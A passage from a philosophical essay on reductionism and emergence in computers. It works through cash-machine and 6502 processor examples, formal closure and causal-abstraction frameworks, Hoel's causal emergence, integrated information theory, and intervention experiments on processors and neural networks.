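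Putnam held that even if one could deduce the peg's behaviour from its particles, the deduction wouldn't explain it, because it would hide the relevant features among irrelevant information. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, replies that a reductionist needs only the deduction. This reply is fair if the question is whether physics fixes what the peg does, but accepting it means conceding that the calculator might deduce everything and still explain some of it badly.

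Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, argues that an account of the particles explains why the peg failed to go through the hole, even if it is longer than Putnam wanted. We would reject an explanation that cited the peg's green colour, because the colour played no causal part, but the particles did play one. Sober thinks that preferring a general explanation to a detailed one is a matter of taste. Researchers who ask why smoking causes cancer want to know which ingredients of the smoke are responsible, and they would still want to know if those ingredients differed between cigarettes.

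Sober's argument is convincing for a single peg, because someone who calculates how its particles move leaves out none of the causes. But if we ask why pegs of wood, steel and glass all get stuck, separate accounts of the three leave out what they have in common. Putnam's example shows that the microphysical record lacks a generalisation across cases.

### Searching through possible histories

A reductionist can answer that the calculator could examine more than one history. With unlimited computing power, it could apply the laws to every possible starting state and look for the pattern.

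Sober describes how the result would explain a higher-level law. For the cash machine with a request for 80, the derivation starts from many microphysical generalisations, each of the form "this pattern of charges leads to these currents in the motor". We join these into one long statement with "or" and add two bridge principles: the balance is at least 80 exactly when one of those patterns is present, and the machine pays exactly when one of those currents flows. It follows that the machine pays if the balance is at least 80. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a list joined by "or" can't be a law. Sober answers that the law that water boils above 100 °C is also a list, since it covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on.

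The more serious difficulty is that the bridge principles contain the words "balance" and "pays". The calculator needs these words, or something equivalent, even to begin the search. To exclude possible starting states in which the machine is on fire or its atoms lie scattered on a beach, the calculator has to know what counts as a working cash machine. The calculator also has to count the release of any four 20s as the same outcome, whichever notes they are. So the search already uses the higher-level description it was supposed to replace.

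The reductionist could widen the search further by having the calculator try every possible way of grouping microphysical states and keep the groupings that give short, reliable rules. One of these would sort the memory's states by the number they store. Nothing seems to rule this out in principle. Ellis and Drossel themselves allow that one might logically deduce Bubblesort from the flow of electrons, though they think no coarse-graining could yield it. But a calculator who succeeded would have discovered the balance and would still be relying on it. This is a problem for the view that microphysical descriptions explain everything worth explaining, but not for completeness, because the calculator found the grouping using only microphysical states and laws.

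Haug argues in *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* that even a complete list of the peg's possible realisers would be a worse explanation than the geometric one. Each entry would include details that don't affect whether the peg fits, such as the bonds between its atoms and the angles between those bonds. Haug would consider this a defect even if there were only one way to make a peg and the list had a single entry.

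### One payment and one rule

Suppose the calculator follows every electron from the keypad to the motor while a cash machine pays 80 from a balance of 120. The resulting trace explains the payment. Suppose also that the bank has a thousand machines, some of which store balances as charge and others in magnetised material, and that all of them pay whenever the balance and the limit cover the request. The trace of the one payment, during which the processor never ran the refusal routine, fits this rule. It also fits a rule of paying whenever the balance is an even number, or whenever it is over 100. If the balance is stored in eight bits, there are 255 other possible balances, and each could lead to payment or refusal, so about $6 \times 10^{76}$ different rules agree with the trace.

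The machine's full physical state contains more than the trace, because the refusal routine is still in its memory. From that state and the laws, the calculator can work out what this machine would have done with each of the other balances, which gives the rule for this machine. The calculator has to examine the other 999 to learn that they follow it too, and the question would then be why machines with such different insides agree.

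Part of the answer is that the bank wanted one rule and had engineers install it in every machine, much as the two black boxes agree because Al and Bo described the same world. The machines share this cause, but a record of one withdrawal would leave it out because it happened years before.

The answer must also explain why the differences between the machines don't matter. Fodor, in a passage that Abbott quotes, found it "entirely mysterious" that stable large-scale regularities emerge from so much small-scale confusion. It is less mysterious in a computer, because engineers build the stability in. Each gate accepts a fairly wide range of voltages as a 1 and another range as a 0, but its output is close to either the full supply voltage or zero. Both are far from the next gate's switching threshold, so small errors die out instead of building up. The calculator could confirm this from the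 physics of each gate, but would have to group the voltages into 0s and 1s to see that it explains why a thousand machines follow the same rule.

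## Mathematical models of when a higher level is self-contained

Engineers who group voltages into 0s and 1s can ignore the exact voltages and still predict what a chip will do. Most ways of grouping the chip's states would not allow such predictions. Several researchers have tried to state mathematically when a grouping gives higher-level variables that are enough to predict or control one another. Some of them think the mathematics also shows that higher levels have causal power.

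### Two routes to the same balance

Carroll and Parola start from a condition much like the "meshing" of levels in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. Let $a$ be the complete microphysical state and $E_\alpha$ the rule that takes it to the state a short time later. Let $\Phi$ be a coarse-graining, which assigns each microphysical state a higher-level state, and let $E_\beta$ be the higher-level rule. The higher-level theory emerges from the lower one if

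$$\Phi(E_\alpha(a)) = E_\beta(\Phi(a)).$$

Mathematicians say that a diagram of these maps commutes, because both routes through it end in the same place. In the cash machine, one route is to let the charges evolve until the payment is over and then read the number in memory, which is 40. The other is to read the 120 first and subtract 80. If the two routes agree for every working machine, we can predict the new balance without knowing anything about the charges. (Carroll and Parola allow the condition to hold only approximately and only for some starting states, which excludes machines that are on fire.)

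Suppose we recorded only whether the balance was at least 100. After a withdrawal of 80, a balance of 120 becomes 40 and a balance of 200 becomes 120. Both accounts start in the same group but end in different ones, so no rule based only on the groups can be right for both. Recording only whether the balance is odd or even does satisfy the condition, because a request for 80 doesn't change that, whether the machine pays or refuses. But it doesn't tell us whether the machine will pay, so a variable can be self-contained without being very useful.

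Carroll and Parola distinguish four types of emergence.

| Type | How the higher level relates to the lower | Example | Does the lower-level state fix what happens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A coarse-graining of a system with no natural division into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics | Yes |
| 1, local | Each higher-level part consists of a particular group of lower-level parts | The motion of the Earth's centre of mass | Yes |
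| 2, nonlocal | Higher-level variables depend on widely scattered parts | A treaty between countries | Yes |
| 3, augmented | Some higher-level variables don't depend on the lower-level state at all | Consciousness, according to some theories | No |

They call local emergence "direct" if a short formula gives the higher-level state and "incompressible" if one needs something closer to a long list.

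They don't say where software belongs. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) calls temperature local and direct, because the temperature at a place depends only on nearby particles and is essentially their average kinetic energy. A stored balance seems to belong in the same category, since it depends on eight memory cells and we calculate it by adding the place values of the 1s.

For security, a bank could instead split the balance between two data centres, storing a randomly chosen string of bits, 10110101, in one and 11001101 in the other. Writing a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere gives 01111000, or 120. Neither data centre holds any information about the balance by itself, so this would be nonlocal emergence, although the formula for recovering the balance is still short.

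The bank's debt to the customer does not seem to be a case of augmented emergence. The same state of the computer is compatible with a debt of 120 or, in the training room, with no debt, but that state leaves out the customer's past deposits and the contract with the bank. A wider state that includes them may well fix the debt. The debt also has no direct effect on the electrons, whereas the extra variables in augmented emergence would.

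Types 0, 1 and 2 assume that the lower level is complete, and Type 3 denies it. The commuting diagram is not evidence for completeness, because it already assumes a rule, $E_\alpha$, that takes each lower-level state to the next one (or to the probabilities of the next ones). Ellis doubts that any such rule covers a whole computer, so he would presumably object to the diagram whether or not it commutes.

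### Three kinds of closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Fernando Rosas and colleagues ask when a large-scale process is self-contained the way software is. They write $X$ for the microscopic process and $Z = f(X)$ for a coarse-graining of it. When a computer executes c=a+b, $X$ is everything that happens in the hardware and $Z$ is the sequence of values of a, b and c.

Informational closure is about prediction. It holds if the past of $Z$ is as good a guide to the future of $Z$ as the whole past of $X$ is:

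$$I(Z_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}) = I(X_{\text{past}};Z_{\text{future}}).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Suppose our higher-level description includes a and c but leaves out b, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability each time the script runs. If a is 3, we can't tell whether c will be 3 or 4. Someone who inspects the hardware can, so they have one more bit of information about c than we do. Once we include b, inspecting the hardware adds no information about c.

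In this paper's sense, a higher level $Z$ is causally closed if every difference in the hardware's past that matters to the future of $Z$ is visible in the past of $Z$ itself. To test this, we first group all the hardware's past histories, putting two together if they give the same probabilities for the future of $Z$. We then group the past histories of $Z$ in the same way. If the two sets of groups match one to one, $Z$ is causally closed. Someone who wants c to be 9 can then set a to 5 and b to 4 without checking how the memory stores them.

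The third kind, computational closure, treats each set of groups as the states of a simple machine, which moves from one state to another as new data arrive. A higher level is computationally closed if we can simplify the microscopic level's machine into the higher level's machine by merging states.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. They also prove that, for coarse-grainings of the present state, these imply computational closure but not the other way round. As a counterexample to the converse, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin every second and its display always shows the previous toss. The display is not informationally closed, because someone who looks inside the machine can predict the next display, while someone who sees only earlier displays can't. But it is computationally closed, because the best model of the display on its own has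 a single state, "heads or tails with equal probability", which we can get from any more detailed model by merging all its states.

A computer can have many self-contained levels. Whether c is odd depends only on whether a and b are odd, so these three facts form a smaller self-contained level within the level of the numbers. The microscopic level is at one extreme, and a level with a single state that never changes is at the other. A program can therefore be self-contained without making the physics beneath it any less self-contained.

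The definitions also include some levels that nobody would call software. If part of a system is pure noise, that part is informationally closed, because nothing at any level helps to predict it. If a bank keeps a spare copy of a balance, each copy counts as a separate closed level. Rosas and colleagues deal with both cases by comparing the machines. The noise has a trivial machine with one state, and the two copies count as one computation because they have the same machine.

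A real bank balance is not informationally closed over a day. Its history predicts the next withdrawal poorly, and a complete physical description that included the customer walking towards the cash machine would predict it better. The balance is self-contained only if we take deposits and requests as given, as the script does with a and b. Ellis and Drossel's point about inputs that arrive later therefore applies to the program as much as to the hardware.

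This framework is neutral on whether physics is causally complete. The microscopic process $X$ can be random, and it can be whatever someone has managed to measure. Rosas and colleagues say that the causal interpretation is secure only if the description of $X$ leaves out nothing relevant. Otherwise, the interpretation is a best guess from the available data. If something non-physical disturbed the hardware, researchers could still apply the definitions, though they might mistake the disturbance for noise.

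### Causal abstraction

Predictions from undisturbed behaviour may not tell us what would happen if someone interfered. Geiger and colleagues therefore use a condition that replaces the passage of time with interventions in Woodward's sense. They start with a detailed causal model $\mathcal{L}$ and a simpler one $\mathcal{H}$. Each consists of variables and rules that give each variable's value from the values of others. One map, $\tau$, translates the detailed values into the simpler ones, and another, $\omega$, translates interventions. The pair is an exact transformation if

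$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Suppose a technician changes the charges in three cells so that 120 becomes 50. We can run the altered circuit and translate the result, or translate the change into "set the balance to 50" and run the program. In both cases the machine refuses to pay 80.

Geiger and colleagues show how a small neural network can implement the circuit that checks whether two pairs match. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two match and $B_2$ to 1 if the last two match, and outputs 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ agree. Engineers call each of these checks an XNOR gate. The network has no such gates. Its units only add up weighted inputs and replace any negative total with zero. The first layer calculates

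$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2-x_1),$$

and does the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$ to get $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let $d_1 = h_1+h_2$ and $d_2 = h_3+h_4$. Each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. After another layer of four units, the network's output is

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |d_1-d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1+d_2)\big).$$

| First pair | Second pair | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | $y$ | Circuit's output |
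|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Match | Differ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Differ | Match | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Differ | Differ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the translation, $B_1$ is 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are equal, $B_2$ is 1 when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are equal, and the circuit's output is 1 when $y$ is zero. The four units in the second layer don't correspond to anything in the circuit.

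The network also has to respond correctly to interference. With inputs 1, 1, 0 and 0, both pairs match and the circuit outputs 1. If we force $B_2$ to 0, the output changes to 0. We make the corresponding change in the network by setting $h_3$ to 1 and leaving $h_4$ at 0. This makes $y$ equal to 0.01, which also translates to 0. The network corresponds to the circuit only for values that the units can take in response to some input. If we set both $h_3$ and $h_4$ to 2, which no input would do, $y$ would be 0.04, although the two units are equal.

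Causal abstraction also leaves open whether physics is causally complete. The detailed model must be accurate about the interventions under study, but it can describe transistors or artificial neurons instead of electrons. The detailed and higher-level models both describe causes, and the condition gives no reason to favour either.

### Can any machine implement any program?

In a network that learns from examples, $B_1$ may not have its own separate group of units. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a translation to recombine the detailed variables before grouping them. The problem is that a sufficiently complicated translation can match almost any program to almost any machine.

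Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an early version of the problem. Suppose a stone warms from 20.1 to 20.2 degrees while a cash machine pays out 80. We could label the first temperature "a balance of 120" and the second "a balance of 40", and say that the stone has carried out the subtraction. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) rules this out by requiring the labels to work for all the inputs the program can take, not just for one run. The stone fails this requirement because it takes no input from the customer and would have warmed in the same way if the customer had asked for 60.

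A cleverer trick passes this test. It uses a memory that only stores the old balance and the request, and a translation that maps each such pair to the balance that should remain. For example, 120 and 80 translate to 40, and 120 and 60 to 60. The translation gives the right answer for every input because it does the subtraction itself.

Geiger and colleagues report a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others that shows how far this problem extends. If a neural network performs a task correctly, is large enough and loses almost no information from layer to layer, then for any algorithm for that task, there is a translation under which the network implements it. However, Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding such translations in practice.

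If implementation were this easy, "this memory holds 120" would describe our choice of labels more than the memory, and the balance would be a poor candidate for a cause. One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations of the space of a network's possible states. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition but say an implementation may explain very little. We usually want to know how a system will handle new inputs, and a contrived translation is unlikely to help us predict that. Kanai and Ma add a stricter condition, that the distinctions we draw between states must affect how the system itself behaves.

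A bank's computer easily meets that stricter condition. As *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) points out, we know by construction which parts of a digital computer correspond to the variables of its program. The circuits that follow are also wired to use those parts in the same way, whatever anyone intends. The comparison circuit gives the cell for 64 twice the weight of the cell for 32 and signals the motor accordingly. In the idle memory, by contrast, nothing is wired to respond to the 40, because it exists only in our translation.

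### Effective information

In 2013, Erik Hoel and co-authors used a measure called effective information to argue that a higher level can have stronger causal relationships than the level beneath it. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and record which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the states we set and the states that follow.

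Suppose a memory cell can hold four different amounts of charge. Three of them count as a 1, and the charge moves at random among these three, with equal probability each time. The fourth counts as a 0 and stays put. If we set each amount a quarter of the time, each also comes next a quarter of the time, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. If we know that we set the fourth amount, no uncertainty remains. If we know that we set one of the other three, $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, remains. The effective information is therefore

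$$2 - \tfrac{3}{4}\log_2 3 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

We can also describe the cell only as holding a 1 or a 0. Each value stays as it is, so if we set the cell to 1 half of the time and to 0 the other half, the value we set completely determines the next one. The effective information is therefore 1 bit. By this measure, the higher level has more causal power than the charges that make it up.

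The obvious objection is that we did two different experiments. Setting the cell to 1 half of the time means using the three upper amounts of charge half of the time between them, or one-sixth each if we treat them equally. If we set the four amounts with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, they come next with the same probabilities. The uncertainty about the next state is then about 1.79 bits, of which 0.79 remains on average once we know what we set:

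$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 3 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

The higher level loses its advantage when we use matching interventions at both levels. Grouping states can lose information but can't create any, so the higher level never has more effective information than the lower one.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that critics had objected to the equal weights, and agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on them. The revised theory replaces effective information with measures that don't rely on this choice. One of them combines how reliably each cause leads to a single effect with how reliably each effect points back to a single cause. It equals the effective information divided by $\log_2 n$, the maximum for a level with $n$ states. Hoel still recommends weighting the states equally at each level, because otherwise measuring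 how strongly a light switch affects a bulb would require weighting the switch's positions by the number of atoms in each, and nobody studies switches that way.

In our memory cell, the lower level scores 0.81/2, or about 0.41, and the higher level scores 1. With matching interventions the scores are 0.5 and 1. The higher level still scores higher because both levels carry one bit from one moment to the next, but four amounts of charge could have carried two. The new measure gives the higher level a higher score for leaving out distinctions that don't affect what happens next. Ignoring those distinctions is good design in a memory cell, but that doesn't show that the 1 or 0 does anything the charge doesn't do.

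The revised measure also detects emergence that the original missed. Suppose a system has eight states in two groups of four, and moves at random within its current group. With equal weights, both levels have 1 bit of effective information, so the original measure finds no emergence. On the revised measure, the lower level scores one-third and the higher level scores 1. If the system instead always stays in its current state, both levels score 1. The two groups are still perfectly self-contained, but Hoel would say they contribute nothing of their own. Hoel therefore thinks that showing that a level is closed, as Rosas and colleagues do, does not show that it adds anything causally.

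Hoel doesn't deny completeness, and contrasts causal emergence with theories that do. Causal emergence can occur even when the higher level reduces completely to the lower one. In the memory cell, for example, the present charge fixes the probability of each possible next charge. But Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if each lower-level state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to. This concession is important because both classical mechanics and the Schrödinger equation have this property for an isolated system.

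Hoel replies that such a description would have to cover the whole universe, with nobody outside to intervene, so it would contain no causes. Any smaller system has some uncertainty because of its surroundings. This reply defends the use of the measure in ordinary science, but it also means that the memory cell's score depends partly on where we draw its boundary. The choice of boundary likewise affects whether a pendulum's Hamiltonian varies with time.

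### Integrated information and the computer's hardware

Integrated information theory leads to a very different view of software. Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed it as a theory of consciousness, but it rests on a general claim about causes. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Only what exists can cause* that something exists physically if it can both make a difference and be affected. To exist as one thing in its own right, it must also have causal power over itself as a whole.

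To measure this, we divide a system into parts, cut the connections between them and calculate how much power over itself the system loses. Take two memory cells that copy each other's bits at every tick of a clock. If we cut the wires between them, neither affects the other, so the connected pair has power that its parts lack. If each cell simply keeps its own bit, there is nothing to cut, and the pair is two separate things. If several overlapping sets of parts are integrated to some degree, only the most integrated set counts under the theory.

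In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied this analysis to a basic computer that stores its program in memory. The computer simulated another system of on-off units and reproduced its function completely. In the version that Tononi and colleagues describe, the simulated system has four units and the computer has 117. The computer's causal structure differed from that of the system it simulated, and it stayed the same whatever the computer was simulating.

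*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) explains how this can happen. Two systems can go through the same sequence of states even though their components affect one another in very different ways. If two units in the original system are wired to each other, the computer may represent them as two bits in memory that have no direct connection, and update them one after the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a program's logic may be highly integrated when the hardware that executes it is not. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that a computer would probably be many small causal entities rather than one, regardless of its software.

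This is compatible with the view that a program is a self-contained causal level, because the two analyses measure different things. Engineers design memory cells to disturb one another as little as possible, so the eight cells that store 120 have almost no integration while they hold the number. Yet changing the number to 50 leads to a refusal, so a balance can be a cause in the interventionist sense without being an entity in Tononi and colleagues' sense. To conclude that the balance causes nothing, one must also accept their principle that only such entities can be causes.

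Both that principle and the theory are controversial. Kanai and Ma object that tying the analysis to the units of the hardware is itself a choice that someone makes from outside. *The unfolding argument* objects to every theory that identifies consciousness with a causal structure. It points out that a network with feedback and one without can behave in exactly the same way, so experiments that rely on behaviour couldn't tell us which structure matters. This is a serious problem for a theory of consciousness, but it matters less for the claim about computers, because an engineer can open the machine and check which gates affect which.

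The theory's position on completeness depends on whether completeness is about what fixes an event or what causes it. Tononi and colleagues begin with the smallest units and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, so their models assume that the lower level fixes the chances of what happens. But they say that when a person freely raises a hand, the person is the cause, "not our neurons or atoms". They therefore reject completeness as a claim about microphysical causes, at least for actions of this kind. In a cash machine, they would count small pieces of hardware as causes, but not the program. Kim's followers say something similar about the balance, for a different reason.

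## Experiments that intervene on processors and neural networks

Causal abstraction requires that a change to a program and the matching change to its hardware have the same result. Researchers can check this on processors and neural networks by altering the system at one level and recording what happens at another.

### Loading a different program

The simplest test, from Ellis and Drossel, is to load a different program into the same hardware and check that different currents flow. They didn't measure the currents, but the result isn't in doubt. Attackers have even recovered secret keys from smart cards by recording small variations in the current a chip draws as it computes.

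Ellis and Drossel also describe changing a sorting program so that the list comes out in reverse order, both in memory and on paper. This may take only a tiny physical change. The MOS 6502, a processor from 1975, has one instruction that jumps if the last comparison needed no borrow (10110000) and another that jumps if it did (10010000). The two codes differ by one bit, so changing that bit can turn ascending order into descending order.

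The order of the list therefore depends on the program, but also on the charge that stores that one bit.

| What someone changes | Same program? | Same physical state? | Printed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the program to different memory cells | Yes | No | Same order |
| Reverses the comparison | No | No | Reverse order |
| Reverses the comparison but leaves every charge and circuit alone | No | Yes | Impossible to set up |

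In the first two cases, the order of the list depends on the program and not on which cells hold it. That is a good reason to describe the machine in terms of its program. But someone who thinks the program is nothing more than its physical encoding would predict both results, since the processor's circuits fetch the same instructions from either place. Only the third case could distinguish between the two views, and synchronic supervenience rules that case out.

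### A complete record of a processor

The best-known experiment of this kind also used the 6502. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether neuroscientists' methods for studying brains could reveal how the chip works. Engineers already know that it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in a few eight-bit stores called registers.

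An earlier project had dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon and traced 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator uses this wiring to calculate the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to run the start of the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. This was, in effect, Ellis and Drossel's test in simulation, and the same transistors showed a different rhythm of activity in each game.

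Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to conclude that some of the 186 transistors are "*Donkey Kong* transistors", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. An engineer testing a cash machine could make the same mistake. Suppose the memory cell for 16 in the account balance always reads 0, and a customer asks for 80. The machine reads a balance of 120 as 104 and still pays, but it reads a balance of 80 as 64 and refuses. An engineer who tested only the balance of 120 would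 conclude that the cell had no role in payments.

Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it, so a transistor that is normally on could pass the test even if the chip couldn't work without it.

The other methods found plenty of structure, but little of it explained the chip.

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The transistors are all of one physical type |
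| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The ones shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) | The registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic | This is true, but the accumulator also affects the registers, which the method missed in *Pitfall* |
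| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | This is true, but reveals little about how the chip processes information |

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas says there is an "incredibly vast" gap between knowing that a broken transistor stops a game and understanding how that transistor helps the chip compute. The study had enough data, but Jonas and Kording say that the games mixed many operations together, which made it hard to isolate any one of them. They say that better methods would search explicitly for a hierarchy. If they had started from the knowledge that processors contain adders, they could have looked for them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise says that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures do what.

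This is good evidence that people can have a complete lower-level record of a machine and still not understand it, but not that the record leaves out a cause. If anything, the simulator suggests that no cause is missing, because it runs commercial software using only the wiring, a rule for how transistors switch and the bits of the game, with no separate influence from the program added. However, the simulator treats transistors as simple switches, so its success supports the view that transistors form a self-contained level and is weaker evidence about electrons.

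The simulator also shows that someone can predict a system's behavior without explaining it. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), a response to Jonas and Kording, defines reverse engineering as giving a short and faithful summary of a system. Storing a simulation of the whole system doesn't count, so by this standard someone could predict everything the 6502 does and still not have reverse-engineered it.

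### Tracing causes between transistors

Kording returned to the chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (Wang and Kording, 2022). He and Wang perturbed every transistor that had its own pattern of activity and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. In the first part of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs were cause and effect.

The effects also varied over time. Perturbing transistor 452 changed many other transistors at one moment, but very few at two earlier moments. Wang and Kording think this is partly because the games console's graphics chip was interacting with the processor. So even in a machine with fixed wiring, a transistor's effects depend on the state of everything around it. Ellis and Drossel are right to stress context, but the context here consists of other circuits.

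Wang and Kording then trained a neural network to pick out the causal pairs from recordings of undisturbed activity. They trained it on half of the transistors and tested it on the other half. Their main measure was average precision, on which a perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about the proportion of pairs that are causal. On *Donkey Kong* the network averaged 0.48, while none of the standard methods averaged more than 0.13. It did about as well on the other two games, though they had trained it only on *Donkey Kong*.

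The undisturbed recordings therefore contained more information about causes than standard methods could extract. But the network had learned from thousands of experiments in which the causes were already known, and it found links between transistors, not between registers or instructions.

### Swapping the internal states of a neural network

Trained neural networks are harder to understand than a 6502, because nobody designed the algorithm they use. A researcher may suspect that certain units carry a higher-level variable, such as whether two inputs match. To test this, the researcher can use an interchange intervention:

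1. Run the network on one input and record the state of those units.
2. Run it on a second input, but overwrite the units with the recorded state.
3. Check whether the output is what the higher-level model predicts for that change in the variable.

This method, also called activation patching, sets the units only to values that they take on real inputs.

A small example network from Geiger and colleagues illustrates the procedure. It takes two pairs of bits and outputs yes if the bits match in both pairs or differ in both. Its units $h_3$ and $h_4$ are supposed to encode whether the second pair matches. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the output is no. On the input 0, 0, 0, 1, the second pair differs, and the two units are 0 and 1. If we copy those values into the first run, the network should behave as if both pairs differed, and its output does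 change to yes.

We can also change the units without changing the variable. The two values in the second pair differ whether the units are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and swapping one state for the other doesn't affect the answer. This is another case of Woodward's conditional irrelevance.

Researchers usually report the proportion of swaps that turn out as predicted. The network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 combinations of a first and second run, and the prediction is correct in all of them. If we had wrongly assumed that $h_1$ and $h_2$ carried the information about the second pair, the prediction would have been correct in only 128, the number expected from guessing.

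### Testing the tests

A perfect score on these swaps doesn't guarantee that the higher-level description is right. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten simulated systems whose correct higher-level descriptions are known to test whether more than thirty measures could tell those descriptions from faulty versions. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and some of those failed too.

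One of the systems is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A compiler built it from a short program that ranks the numbers in a list, so its algorithm was known in advance. Méloux and colleagues compared the correct description with one that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, in which case it predicts the top rank instead of the bottom one. In a random list of 15 different numbers, this happens one time in 15. They calculated that detecting the error with 95 per cent reliability would take about 2.5 interventions for each number in the list, or about 38 for a list of 15. Their measurements closely followed this linear relationship. The number of interventions needed depended mainly on how rare the error was, not on the size of the network.

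Méloux and colleagues also studied the 6502. They compared simulations of its transistors, logic gates and instructions, using the numbers in the registers as the common variables. In the faulty versions, the top bit of the accumulator always stayed at 0. If a bank's computer had this fault, it would turn a balance of 200 into 72 but leave 120 unchanged, so a test limited to small balances would miss it. Their new measure, the causal abstraction error, separated correct from faulty versions in every system. They succeeded on the chip on which Jonas and Kording's methods had failed, but their task was easier because they already knew about the registers and only had to check a description, not discover one.

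Interchange interventions missed some of the errors. Suppose a system doubles a number $x$ and then adds 3, but the proposed description is that it triples $x$, takes two-thirds of the result and adds 3. If we copy the middle state from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$, the system's middle value is 10 and the description's is 15, but both give 13 as the output. The test compares only outputs, so the description gets a perfect score.

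Whether this is an error depends on the translation. The description is wrong if 10 in the system has to mean 10 in the description, but the two agree completely if 10 in the system may stand for 15.

A hidden backup causes a different problem. In another example, the output is 1 if the main signal is 1, or if exactly one of two other switches is on. The proposed description leaves out both switches, which normally stay off, so changing the main signal alone will never reveal the omission. Méloux and colleagues' measure detects the omission by also disturbing the parts of the system that the description treats as irrelevant. Similarly, a bank that wanted to know whether its payments depended on the main copy of a balance would also have to disturb the spare copy.

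### Translations that do the calculation themselves

Interchange tests don't escape the problem behind Sutter and colleagues' theorem, because a translation that does the work itself can pass them too.

Suppose a network correctly decides whether to pay, and its first layer only copies the account balance and the requested amount. Someone claims that this layer calculates the difference between them, but the subtraction is done by the translation they use to interpret the layer. If we replace the layer's values of 120 and 80 with 50 and 80 from another run, the translated difference changes from 40 to −30. According to the claim, the network should now refuse to pay, and it does. The claim will also give the correct prediction for every other swap. The same method could equally support the claim that the layer calculates the ratio of the two numbers.

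Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't by itself exclude translations that pass because they were made complicated enough. They reduce the risk by letting each part of the system belong to only one higher-level variable, but that wouldn't help here, because the whole layer stands for a single variable. A successful test therefore shows that some grouping of the network's states predicts what interventions will do. To decide whether the network itself calculates the variable, we also have to look at how much of the calculation the translation does.

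### What would count against completeness

Better translations wouldn't settle whether physics is complete because, as Baumgartner points out, every intervention on a higher-level variable also changes its realiser. If physics is complete, the new physical state and its surroundings account for whatever follows. If it is incomplete, the higher-level variable may also have contributed. Both views are consistent with the result, however many programs or internal states we swap.

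Simulations also can't test whether physics is causally complete. The 6502 simulator calculates each state of the transistors from earlier states and inputs, using rules that people wrote. Its lowest level is complete by construction, so a simulated transistor can't depart from those rules.

Evidence against completeness would have to come from real hardware. For example, experimenters could store 01111000 in the same eight cells under two programs, one that uses it as a balance of 120 and one that uses it as the letter x. They would keep the charges, fields and temperature in and around the cells the same, and count how many electrons leaked out. According to known physics, an electron's chance of leaking out depends on its quantum state and local conditions. If electrons leaked out more often under one program than the other, their local physical state couldn't explain the difference.

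Experimenters could look for a similar effect in a transistor's current. A current of one microampere carries about $6 \times 10^{12}$ electrons a second, and that number varies randomly by about 4 parts in 10 million. If nothing else varied, a difference in current of one part in a million between the two programs would be detectable in less than a minute. But different programs heat a chip differently, and a change of a thousandth of a degree can alter a transistor's current by several parts in a million. The experimenters would first have to rule out many ordinary explanations of this kind.

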